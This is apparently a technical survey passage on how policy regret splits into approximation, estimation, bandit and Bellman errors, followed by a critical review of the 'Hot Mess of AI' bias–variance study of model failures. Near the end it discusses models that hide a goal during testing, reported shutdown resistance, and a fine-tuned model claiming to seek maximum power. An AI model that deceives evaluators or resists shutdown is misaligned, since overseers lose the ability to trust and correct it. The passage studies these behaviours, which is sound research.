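In words, the regret is a sum over steps. Each term is the reward that the learned policy would gain by letting the expert choose a single action, averaged over the states the expert visits. To prove it, consider hybrid policies that follow the expert for the first few steps and the learned policy for the rest. Each term is the difference in value between two neighbouring hybrids, so the sum runs from one policy to the other. Hybrids that start with the learned policy and finish with the expert give a mirror-image version:

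$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{x_h\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q^{\pi^*}_h(x_h,\pi^*)-Q^{\pi^*}_h(x_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first version implies Ross and Bagnell's classical bound for behavioural cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates. Suppose that in the expert's states the learned policy picks a different action with average probability $\epsilon$ per step. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, each different action lowers the expected total reward by at most $R$, so the regret over $H$ steps is at most $RH\epsilon$. When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, $R=H$ and the bound is $H^2\epsilon$. A per-step error of 0.001 over 100 steps gives a bound of 10, out of a possible reward of 100.

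Real losses can come close to this. If a car earns a reward of 1 for each step on the road, leaves the road with probability 0.001 per step, and never gets back, it loses an average of 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much.

DAgger, an interactive method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses the problem by collecting data in the states that the learned policy reaches. The developer runs the current policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains. The second version of the lemma then applies. If a single wrong action lowers the expected return by at most $\mu$ when the expert takes over afterwards, the regret is at most $\mu H\epsilon$, which is 0.1 for $\mu=1$ and the same error rate.

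The drop from 10 to 0.1 rests on two assumptions. The error of 0.001 must hold in the states the learned policy reaches, which requires an expert who can answer questions during training. Mistakes must also be easy to correct. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

### Why estimation error need not compound

Foster and colleagues show that behavioural cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth without further access to the expert. They assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy, and they train with log loss, as developers of language models already do. If the expert is deterministic and the class contains $|\Pi|$ policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, training on $n$ demonstrations gives

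$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound depends on the horizon $H$ only through $R$, the range of the total reward. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the learned policy loses at most 1.4% of $R$, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ grows linearly with $H$, and so does the bound.

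This result is consistent with the figure of 10. The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the two policies' actions differ anywhere in a run. The runs are identical until the first difference, so $\rho$ is the same whichever policy is acting, and the regret is at most $R\rho$. A per-step error of 0.001 over 100 steps allows $\rho$ to reach 0.1, which again gives a bound of 10. The two analyses differ in how small they guarantee the error to be after $n$ demonstrations. The older one bounds the per-step error by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$ and multiplies by $H$, while the newer one bounds $\rho$ itself by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. Longer demonstrations contain more actions, and therefore more evidence against a wrong policy, so the per-step error can shrink as the horizon grows.

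The improvement requires that $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with the horizon, which is roughly true when one network chooses the actions at every step. If the developer fits a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the quadratic growth returns, though DAgger can still help. For policies that share parameters across steps, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, interactive or not, can beat a rate of $H/n$ on every problem, even when $\mu=1$.

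Experts who act randomly, as people do when they write, are harder to imitate. For these experts, the main term in the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Regret, as a share of the available reward, stayed level or fell slightly as they lengthened the task. Simplified experiments on text generation gave a similar but less clear result. The experts in the control tasks were policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitating network could probably represent them well. There is less reason to expect this when the experts are people.

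### Why approximation error can

When no policy in the class matches the expert, minimizing log loss can select a much worse policy than the best one available. For example, suppose a deterministic expert performs a 100-step task and the class contains two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except on the 0.1% of runs that begin in an unusual state, where it gives the expert's action 10% probability at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action 99.8% probability at every step of every run.

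| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per demonstration | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Share of runs that depart from the expert | 0.1% | 18% |

Training on unlimited data selects B, although its runs depart from the expert 180 times as often as A's. Log loss counts A's failure at each of the 100 steps in an unusual run, but the departure rate counts that run only once. This mismatch grows with the length of the task.

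If the class also contained the expert's policy, that policy's likelihood after 100 demonstrations would be about 500 million times that of B, and demonstrations twice as long would double the gap in log-likelihood. More data therefore removes estimation error but does not change the choice between A and B.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) establishes a general form of this problem. When the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, next-token prediction can multiply the error of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $H$. With a factor of 100, an unavoidable error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. The paper concludes that there is little hope of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better in the worst case, and it leaves open whether interactive methods could. A worst-case result doesn't show how much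 large language models suffer from the problem, since nobody knows how far they are from representing the people they imitate.

### Logs that record one outcome per decision

A log of past decisions differs from a set of demonstrations. It may contain bad actions, but it records how each one turned out. A news site knows whether a reader clicked on the headline it showed, for example, but not whether the reader would have clicked on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues study this one-step problem, known as an offline contextual bandit, and add a term to the classical split for the missing outcomes. Let $\pi_F$ be the policy that training would produce if the log recorded the outcome of every possible action, and $\pi_B$ the policy that it produces from the actual log. Averaged over datasets, the regret of $\pi_B$ is

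$$\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\pi_F)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_F)-V(\pi_B)}_{\text{bandit error}}.$$

The size of the bandit error depends on how the developer uses the log. A value-based method fits a model of each action's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. A policy-based method directly maximises an estimate of the policy's value,

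$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability with which the logging policy chose action $a_i$ in context $x_i$. This estimate is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, but it fails when the network is large enough to fit every record separately. Suppose that one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0.5, and that the logging policy chooses between them at random. Every recorded reward is positive, so the estimate is highest when the policy always repeats the logged action. In half of the training contexts that is the worse action, which makes the average regret there 0.25. A larger log only adds new contexts with new random actions. The value-based method has no such trouble, because it learns that the actions pay 1 and 0.5.

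Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable if the same prediction is best whichever action was logged. Squared error on rewards is action-stable, but the policy-based objective usually isn't. They prove a lower bound on the policy-based method's regret in the training contexts, and this bound is 0.25 in the example. They also prove that the value-based method's regret is at most $2/\sqrt\tau$ times the root-mean-square error of the predicted rewards, where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any action. This is the earlier coverage bound with a coefficient of at most $1/\sqrt\tau$. Random logging therefore helps a value-based method by covering every action, but harms a policy-based method that uses an overparameterised network.

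To measure bandit error, Brandfonbrener and colleagues needed to know the outcome of every action, so they used a synthetic problem with two actions and 100 training contexts. They kept the contexts and rewards fixed and redrew the logged actions 20 times. The policy-based networks changed greatly between draws, while the value-based networks barely changed. Across 50 new datasets, the policy-based method had a lot of bandit error and the value-based method had almost none.

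They then turned CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, into a bandit problem that gives a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. Adding or subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changed what the policy-based network learned. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.1, it had a large bandit error. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, only the correct label has a positive reward, so the objective is stable, and the method did about as well as the value-based one on one of the two logs. Developers can rarely shift rewards this way, because it requires a baseline that separates the best action from all the others in every context, and finding one is generally as hard as learning the rewards.

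Bandit error can be negative. If the logging policy is nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, copying the logged actions may work better than fitting every action's reward. The advantage of value-based methods also depends on the model class. With a small class, a policy-based method provably comes close to the best policy in the class, but the corresponding guarantee for a value-based method requires the class to contain the true reward function. Switching to a value-based method may therefore reduce bandit error but increase approximation error.

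### Value estimates over many steps

In longer tasks, a value-based method has to estimate long-run values instead of immediate rewards. It usually does this with the Bellman operator, which computes the value of an action from its reward and the estimated value $f$ of the next state:

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi)\big].$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps. The Bellman operator $\mathcal T^\pi$ leaves only the true values $Q^\pi$ unchanged. The Bellman error of an estimate $f$ is $\mathcal T^\pi f-f$.

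Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, use a generalised performance difference lemma to separate errors in the values from errors in the policy. For a single learned policy $\hat\pi$ and a comparator $\pi_c$ that the developer hopes to match, the lemma gives

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_c}\big[f(s,\pi_c)-f(s,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{policy side}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_c}\big[\mathcal T^{\hat\pi}f-f\big]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^{\hat\pi}f\big]}_{\text{value side}}\Big).$$

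Each expectation is over the states and actions that the named policy visits. If $f$ equals $Q^{\hat\pi}$, the Bellman errors vanish, leaving the classical lemma. Otherwise, the value side is large when $f$ is too low along the comparator's path or too high along the learned policy's path. This matches the earlier result that a reward model causes regret by underrating the best policy or overrating the learned one. Pessimistic value estimates keep the last term small.

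The policy side splits further when the policy is a separate network that the developer trains by $K$ updates on $N$ logged state–action pairs. Up to constants and smaller terms, its average is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{a}{\sqrt K}}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{b\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{N}}}_{\text{statistical}},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparator's distribution and the log's, and $a$ and $b$ collect the problem's other constants. Ideally, each update would change an action's log-probability in proportion to the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average. A network can make only certain combinations of changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared part of the advantage that the best combination fails to match. If $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bias is 0.2. The lemma multiplies this by 100 when $\gamma=0.99$,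 for a loss of 20 out of a possible 100 if each step is worth up to 1. More data and more updates leave the bias in place, but a policy network that shares suitable features with the value model can remove it.

The same paper proves that, for a broad family of updates, the policy side of the error can stay large even with unlimited data and exact values. The states share the network's parameters, so an update that improves the action in one state may worsen it in another, and one can't tell from the log how often the comparator visits each state. In a small simulation with data from the comparator itself, an update that fitted the advantages by least squares levelled off at a worse policy. An update that matched the advantages only on average, which in this setting amounts to behavioural cloning, approached the comparator's performance.

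The value side has its own bias, called inherent Bellman error. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, define it for values that are linear in known features. Let $\mathcal Q_t$ be the class of value functions for step $t$, and let $\mathcal T_t$ be the version of the Bellman operator that assumes the best action at the next step. The inherent Bellman error is the largest value over all steps of

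$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal Q_{t+1}}\;\inf_{g\in\mathcal Q_t}\;\sup_{s,a}\;\big|g(s,a)-(\mathcal T_t f)(s,a)\big|.$$

The inherent Bellman error is the largest gap between the result of applying the Bellman operator to a function in the next step's class and the closest function in the current step's class. For example, suppose the next state is a number $s$ between −1 and 1, where one action is worth $s$ and the other $-s$. Both values are linear, but the better action is worth $|s|$, and every straight line misses $|s|$ by at least 0.5 somewhere. Zanette and colleagues prove that a class can contain the exact values of every policy and still have a positive inherent Bellman error. Adding features may not reduce this error, because a larger class also contains more functions to which the operator must be applied.

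If the inherent Bellman error is zero, the error in the values comes only from finite data and shrinks as the log grows. If it is not, repeated use of the operator can amplify the error at each step. Zanette and colleagues avoid the worst of this with an algorithm for learning by trial and error instead of from a log. With $d$ features at each of $H$ steps and an inherent Bellman error of $\mathcal I$, its average regret over $K$ episodes is of order

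$$\frac{Hd}{\sqrt K}+H\sqrt d\,\mathcal I.$$

For 100 steps, 25 features and $\mathcal I=0.001$, the second term stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. The first term falls to 0.5 after 25 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound can't be improved by more than constant and logarithmic factors, but Zanette and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm can run efficiently.

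### Splitting imitation error into reward and policy parts

Some imitation methods learn a reward after all. In adversarial imitation learning, the developer has an expert's demonstrations without rewards and can also let the policy act in the environment. Each round, the algorithm picks a reward function under which the expert does better than the recent policies, then trains the next policy to score well on it. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the resulting regret exactly. Let $G_r(\pi)$ be the expert's lead over policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. For true reward $r^*$, and with $r_k$ and $\pi_k$ the reward and policy in round $k$ of $K$,

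$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_{r^*}(\pi_k)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[G_{r^*}(\pi_k)-G_{r_k}(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_{r_k}(\pi_k)}_{\text{policy error}}.$$

If the expert outperforms the learned policy by 0.3 under the true reward but by only 0.1 under the learned reward, the reward error is 0.2 and the policy error is 0.1. The reward error is zero whenever both rewards give the expert the same lead, even if the rewards themselves differ. Either error can be negative, so two large errors of opposite sign may add up to a small total.

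The reward error consists of an optimisation error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and an error from estimating values with a limited number of demonstrations and trial runs. The policy error comes from the learned model of the environment, so trial runs reduce it but demonstrations don't. These bounds assume that the classes contain the true reward, the true environment and the optimal policy.

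The split also suggests when each approach needs fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method may need fewer when the reward is much simpler than the expert's policy, because it has to identify only the reward, while behavioural cloning has to identify the policy. Behavioural cloning can need fewer when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, because it only has to match the expert's actions, while the adversarial method has to match how often the expert reaches each state. In that setting, the number of demonstrations needed for a regret of $\epsilon$ grows like $1/\epsilon$ for behavioural cloning and $1/\epsilon^2$ for the adversarial method.

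Li and colleagues compared their method with others on three simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations for each. OPT-AIL is an earlier adversarial method that doesn't model the environment.

| Total reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,609 | 4,637 | 5,885 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,857 | 2,697 | 343 |
| OPT-AIL | 3,439 | 4,238 | 2,014 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 3,451 | 4,170 | 5,816 |

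Behavioural cloning's collapse on Humanoid looks like compounding error, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. With only 64 demonstrations, ordinary estimation error could also be large, and the adversarial methods also trained on the task itself (for about 90,000 steps with Li and colleagues' method and 220,000 with OPT-AIL). The researchers didn't measure the reward and policy errors separately, but they varied the size of each network on what appears to be Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the total reward from 4,170 to 4,110, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width lowered it to 705. They take this as evidence that rewards are simpler to represent than policies. However, they shrank the policy network more, and a smaller policy network may also be harder to train, so the drop could reflect optimisation error as well as approximation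 error.

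## Consistent and inconsistent failures of a trained model

A developer can run a finished policy many times on the same task and see whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into bias and variance. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. The title comes from a 2023 conjecture by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

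### Sampling one model instead of retraining it

In the classical definitions, bias and variance are averages over training sets or training runs. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and average over what changes between attempts, which is the random choice of each token and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. For squared error, the two approaches are related by a simple identity. Let $y$ be the target and $f$ the model's output, which depends on the training run $T$ and the random sampling $S$. Then

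$$\mathbb E_{T,S}\big[(y-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(y-\mathbb E_{T,S}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_T\big(\mathbb E_S[f]\big)}_{\text{bias}^2\text{ of one fixed model, on average}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_T\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(f)\big]}_{\text{its variance, on average}}.$$

The middle term is variance in a retraining study, but bias when one model is sampled repeatedly. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that always solves a certain question, and the other half produce one that never does. Retraining would reveal a variance of 0.25, while a developer who repeatedly sampled any one of these models would see none. Bias measured by sampling one model can therefore come from a limited model class, too little data, incomplete training or bad labels, and the measurement doesn't show which.

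For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use log loss. If $f(c)$ is the probability that one sample gives to option $c$, and $c^*$ is the correct option, the expected loss splits into

$$\mathbb E_S\big[-\log f(c^*)\big]=\underbrace{-\log\bar f(c^*)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \bar f(c)\propto\exp\big(\mathbb E_S[\log f(c)]\big).$$

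The central prediction $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add to 1. For example, suppose a question has two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one sample and 0.5 in another. The average loss is 0.40. The central prediction gives the correct option 0.75, so the bias is $-\ln 0.75\approx0.29$ and the variance is the remaining 0.11.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance, over a set of questions $q$:

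$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_q\text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q\text{error}(q)}.$$

It is 0 if the model repeats every mistake exactly and 1 if its central prediction is always right. In the example it is 0.28.

### Why a better model can score as less coherent

The measure is easiest to understand when each attempt either passes or fails. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, with a target of 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the model solves the question. The squared error is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so it averages $1-p$. The average score is $p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is $p(1-p)$. Dividing gives

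$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p.$$

On a single question, error-incoherence equals the success rate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) instead scales the variance by dividing it by 0.25, its largest possible value.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Variance ÷ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
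| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

A model that succeeds 99% of the time behaves almost identically on every attempt, as the last column shows. Its error-incoherence is nearly 1 because its rare failures are exceptions to its usual behavior.

Over many questions, the result also depends on how unevenly the successes are spread. If $m$ is the average success rate and $s^2$ is the variance of the success rates between questions, then

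$$\text{error-incoherence}=m-\frac{s^2}{1-m}.$$

A model that solves each question 80% of the time scores 0.8. A model that always solves the same 80% of the questions and never solves the rest scores 0, although its accuracy is also 80%.

Error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model improves. Suppose a small model always solves half the questions and solves each of the others 10% of the time. If a larger model raises that rate to 60%, the error falls from 0.45 to 0.20, but error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Now suppose the small model solves each question in one half 80% of the time and never solves the others. If a larger model always solves the first half but still never solves the rest, error-incoherence falls from 0.13 to 0.

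Pass/fail scoring also hides variety among failures. A model that never solves a task has an error-incoherence of 0 even if every attempt fails in a different way. Multiple-choice scoring can capture this variety because it records which wrong option the model chose.

Log loss causes a separate problem when the model gives a single letter instead of probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace each zero with about one in a trillion, and the central prediction then puts almost all its probability on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is nearly zero and error-incoherence is about 1, however rarely the model errs. Using the published code, Graham and colleagues found an error-incoherence of 1.0 for a model that answers correctly eight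 times out of nine, and 0.125 for a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the correct one otherwise. The problem affects the results for open-weight models, which gave single letters, but the main results for the frontier models use probabilities.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models at the time of the research in summer 2025, and the open-weight Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also included SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs and unit tests check the result. The researchers also asked the models a set of questions on matters such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

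The experiments used at least 30 samples per question, enough to give stable averages over all questions but not reliable values for single questions. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples consisted of three for each of ten sets of worked examples. This design counts sensitivity to the prompt as variance. If a model always fails a question with one set of examples and always succeeds with the other nine, its success rate is 90% and its error-incoherence under pass/fail scoring is 0.9, even though the failure is predictable from the prompt.

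Error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions on which the model's reasoning was longer on average, or on which it took more actions in coding. This held for every model on GPQA and SWE-bench. Results on the questions about AI risk were noisier, and the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. But it isn't obvious that harder questions should raise error-incoherence. In the pass/fail case, error-incoherence on a single question equals the success rate, so it is lower when the model solves the question less often and 0 when the model never solves it. The finding therefore implies that questions the model always gets wrong account for a larger share of the error among easier questions than among harder ones.

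To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. By the formula above, if accuracy is equal, a higher pass/fail value means that success rates vary less between questions. So when a model reasoned more briefly on a question, it was more likely to be reliably right or wrong.

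In other models, longer and shorter responses may not be equally accurate. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses were less accurate, even among responses to the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply among the longest responses from DeepSeek-R1, but hardly at all for one Qwen3 reasoning model.

The split also doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A critic on LessWrong suggested that a short argument can plausibly support fewer of the answer options than a long one. The link between length and inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than from anything particular to the model. A model might also reason for longer because it is already uncertain between answers.

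Experiments that change the amount of reasoning are better evidence about cause, and they suggest instead that more reasoning makes errors more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. The rate rose from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA's hardest subset, and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

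Althoubi's measure doesn't count switches between right and wrong answers, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Together, they suggest that long reasoning is more a sign of inconsistent answers than a cause of them.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the squared bias stayed the same. If one answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.009 and error-incoherence to 0.09, but leaves an error of 0.11. Averaging can't remove the squared bias, just as it can't remove the error that all members of a reward-model ensemble share. It is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because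 the agent often can't undo an action and try again.

### Model size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though with considerable noise. The pattern was similar on GPQA. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

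The arithmetic of pass/fail scoring could produce this pattern even if no model became more erratic. On most of the easy questions that a smaller model gets right only sometimes, a larger model is always right. Its remaining errors come from a few questions that it always gets wrong, perhaps including some with a faulty answer key. On many hard questions, the larger model is sometimes right where the smaller model was always wrong.

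Graham and colleagues checked this by applying four other measures of consistency to the published data, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, larger models were more consistent by all four measures in all three families, including the two in which error-incoherence rose. The same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less. They are "more incoherent" only in their error-incoherence ratio, which may rise on hard questions because their bias shrinks even faster than their variance.

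Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in a synthetic task. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the minimum, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

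That reading depends on what the variance is calculated across. The models always chose their most likely next token, so repeated runs from one starting point would be identical, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. Suppose the starting points surround the minimum evenly and a model always stops halfway to it. Its endpoints would also surround the minimum evenly, so their average would equal the minimum and all the error would count as variance, even though the model makes the same mistake every time. The training data contained only the correct objective, so the experiment couldn't show how a model with a wrong objective would behave.

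Their third piece of evidence on size is Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which one group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group ranked entities as less coherent when the first group ranked them as more intelligent. The survey is weak evidence about how AI models fail because it records the impressions of only five or six people in each group.

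### Newer models

None of the later studies repeats Hägele and colleagues' measurement on current models, though several are relevant to it. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 questions with high stakes or clear answers. They chose such questions because a consistent model can still vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference. For example, Graham and colleagues report that some models' apparent resistance to shutdown largely disappeared in a later test whose prompt clearly put shutdown ahead of finishing the task. They sampled 20 answers to each question and had another model sort them into groups that contradict each other.

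The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. This doesn't refute the finding about longer reasoning, since the questions were short and Graham and colleagues selected them to make contradictions hard to excuse. The average also measures how inconsistent the models were, not how much of their error came from inconsistency. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues varied the wording around 20 factual questions. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between samples with the same wording, so sensitivity to the prompt may explain only a small part of the variance in studies like Hägele and colleagues'.

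On some tasks, recent models fail quite consistently. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that process images to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance can't explain this much agreement, because there are so many possible sequences. *CLASHarness* (2026) found that computer-using agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tended either to pass every check in a task or to fail many. This suggests that the agents misunderstood whole tasks, but the study compared checks within one attempt, so it doesn't show whether a second attempt would fail in the same way.

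### From test errors to wrong goals

In their blog post on the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Based on their results, they expect such failures to become relatively more likely than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have.

They treat goals that developers trained by mistake separately, by splitting the bias itself:

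$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first part of the bias is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective. (Its name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.) The second part is the deviation of the training objective from what the designers intended. If the intended outcome is 0 on some scale, the training objective favours 3 and the model averages 5, the objective contributes 3 to the bias and the model contributes 2. The parts add up before squaring, so the squared bias is 25, not $2^2+3^2=13$. They can also partly cancel: if the model averages 1 instead, it deviates from its training objective by −2, and the total bias is 1.

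In RLHF the training objective is the learned reward, so the second part of the bias includes everything the reward model gets wrong. The policies that learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments were doing what their reward favoured. Hägele and colleagues believe this part of the bias was negligible in their own tasks, but they didn't measure it. They worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly, because the other part of the bias and the variance should shrink as models improve. Their results give no reason to worry less about faulty rewards, and they call for more research on the problem.

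In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected to the paper's safety conclusion. He argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word, and that a ratio doesn't show how much harm to expect. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent by this measure, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. He also thought that the abstract stressed the few settings in which larger models scored as more incoherent, and that the small models in the synthetic task failed for lack of ability, so their failures are weak evidence about what a capable model would try to do.

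Sohl-Dickstein accepted part of this. He apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written more hastily than the paper, and revised it to explain that the measure concerns only the relative contribution of variance to error. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract uses "incoherence". He also agreed that the broken model counts as coherent. But he maintained that the model in RobertM's example would be safer than one with the proportions reversed, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from run to run. He considered the effect of model size complicated and the effect of task length extremely robust. He added that developers work to reduce total error and don't specifically try to change the share due to variance, so measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

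His defence of the ratio holds only when total error is fixed, in which case inconsistent mistakes are easier to catch by repeating the task and less likely to add up to a plan. But if one model has 100 times the error of another, it can have a much higher error-incoherence and still do more consistent harm. A developer therefore needs the absolute amounts of consistent and inconsistent error, which the paper also reports for many of its tests.

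RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagreed most about strategic deception, which RobertM said the paper assumes away. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the framework counts deception as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is right about how the model behaves once deployed, but its bias is measured on a test. Suppose a model gives the intended answer to every test question, apart from random slips in 1% of samples, and pursues a different goal once deployed. Its measured error-incoherence would be 0.99 and its measured bias almost zero. Low bias on a test is evidence against a hidden goal only if the test includes situations in which the model would act on that goal.

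Researchers can test whether unintended goals are stable by studying models deliberately trained to misbehave. Graham and colleagues tested several, including a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code, a procedure known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics. It averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When asked about its goals, it said in one sample that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world better. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's expectation, but the fine-tuning also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to 78%, so general damage may explain some of the inconsistency. Graham and colleagues also trained two other models to give politically slanted answers on economics. When they mixed ordinary examples into the training data, these models became about as consistent as the original GPT-4.1.

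## Finding which component is at fault

To find what causes a policy's failures, a developer has to change part of the system and measure the effect. The developer can train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula to their losses, or replace one learned part with a better version and measure how much the whole system improves. Sampling a finished policy many times shows only how consistent its failures are.

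### Splitting the loss with a scaling fit

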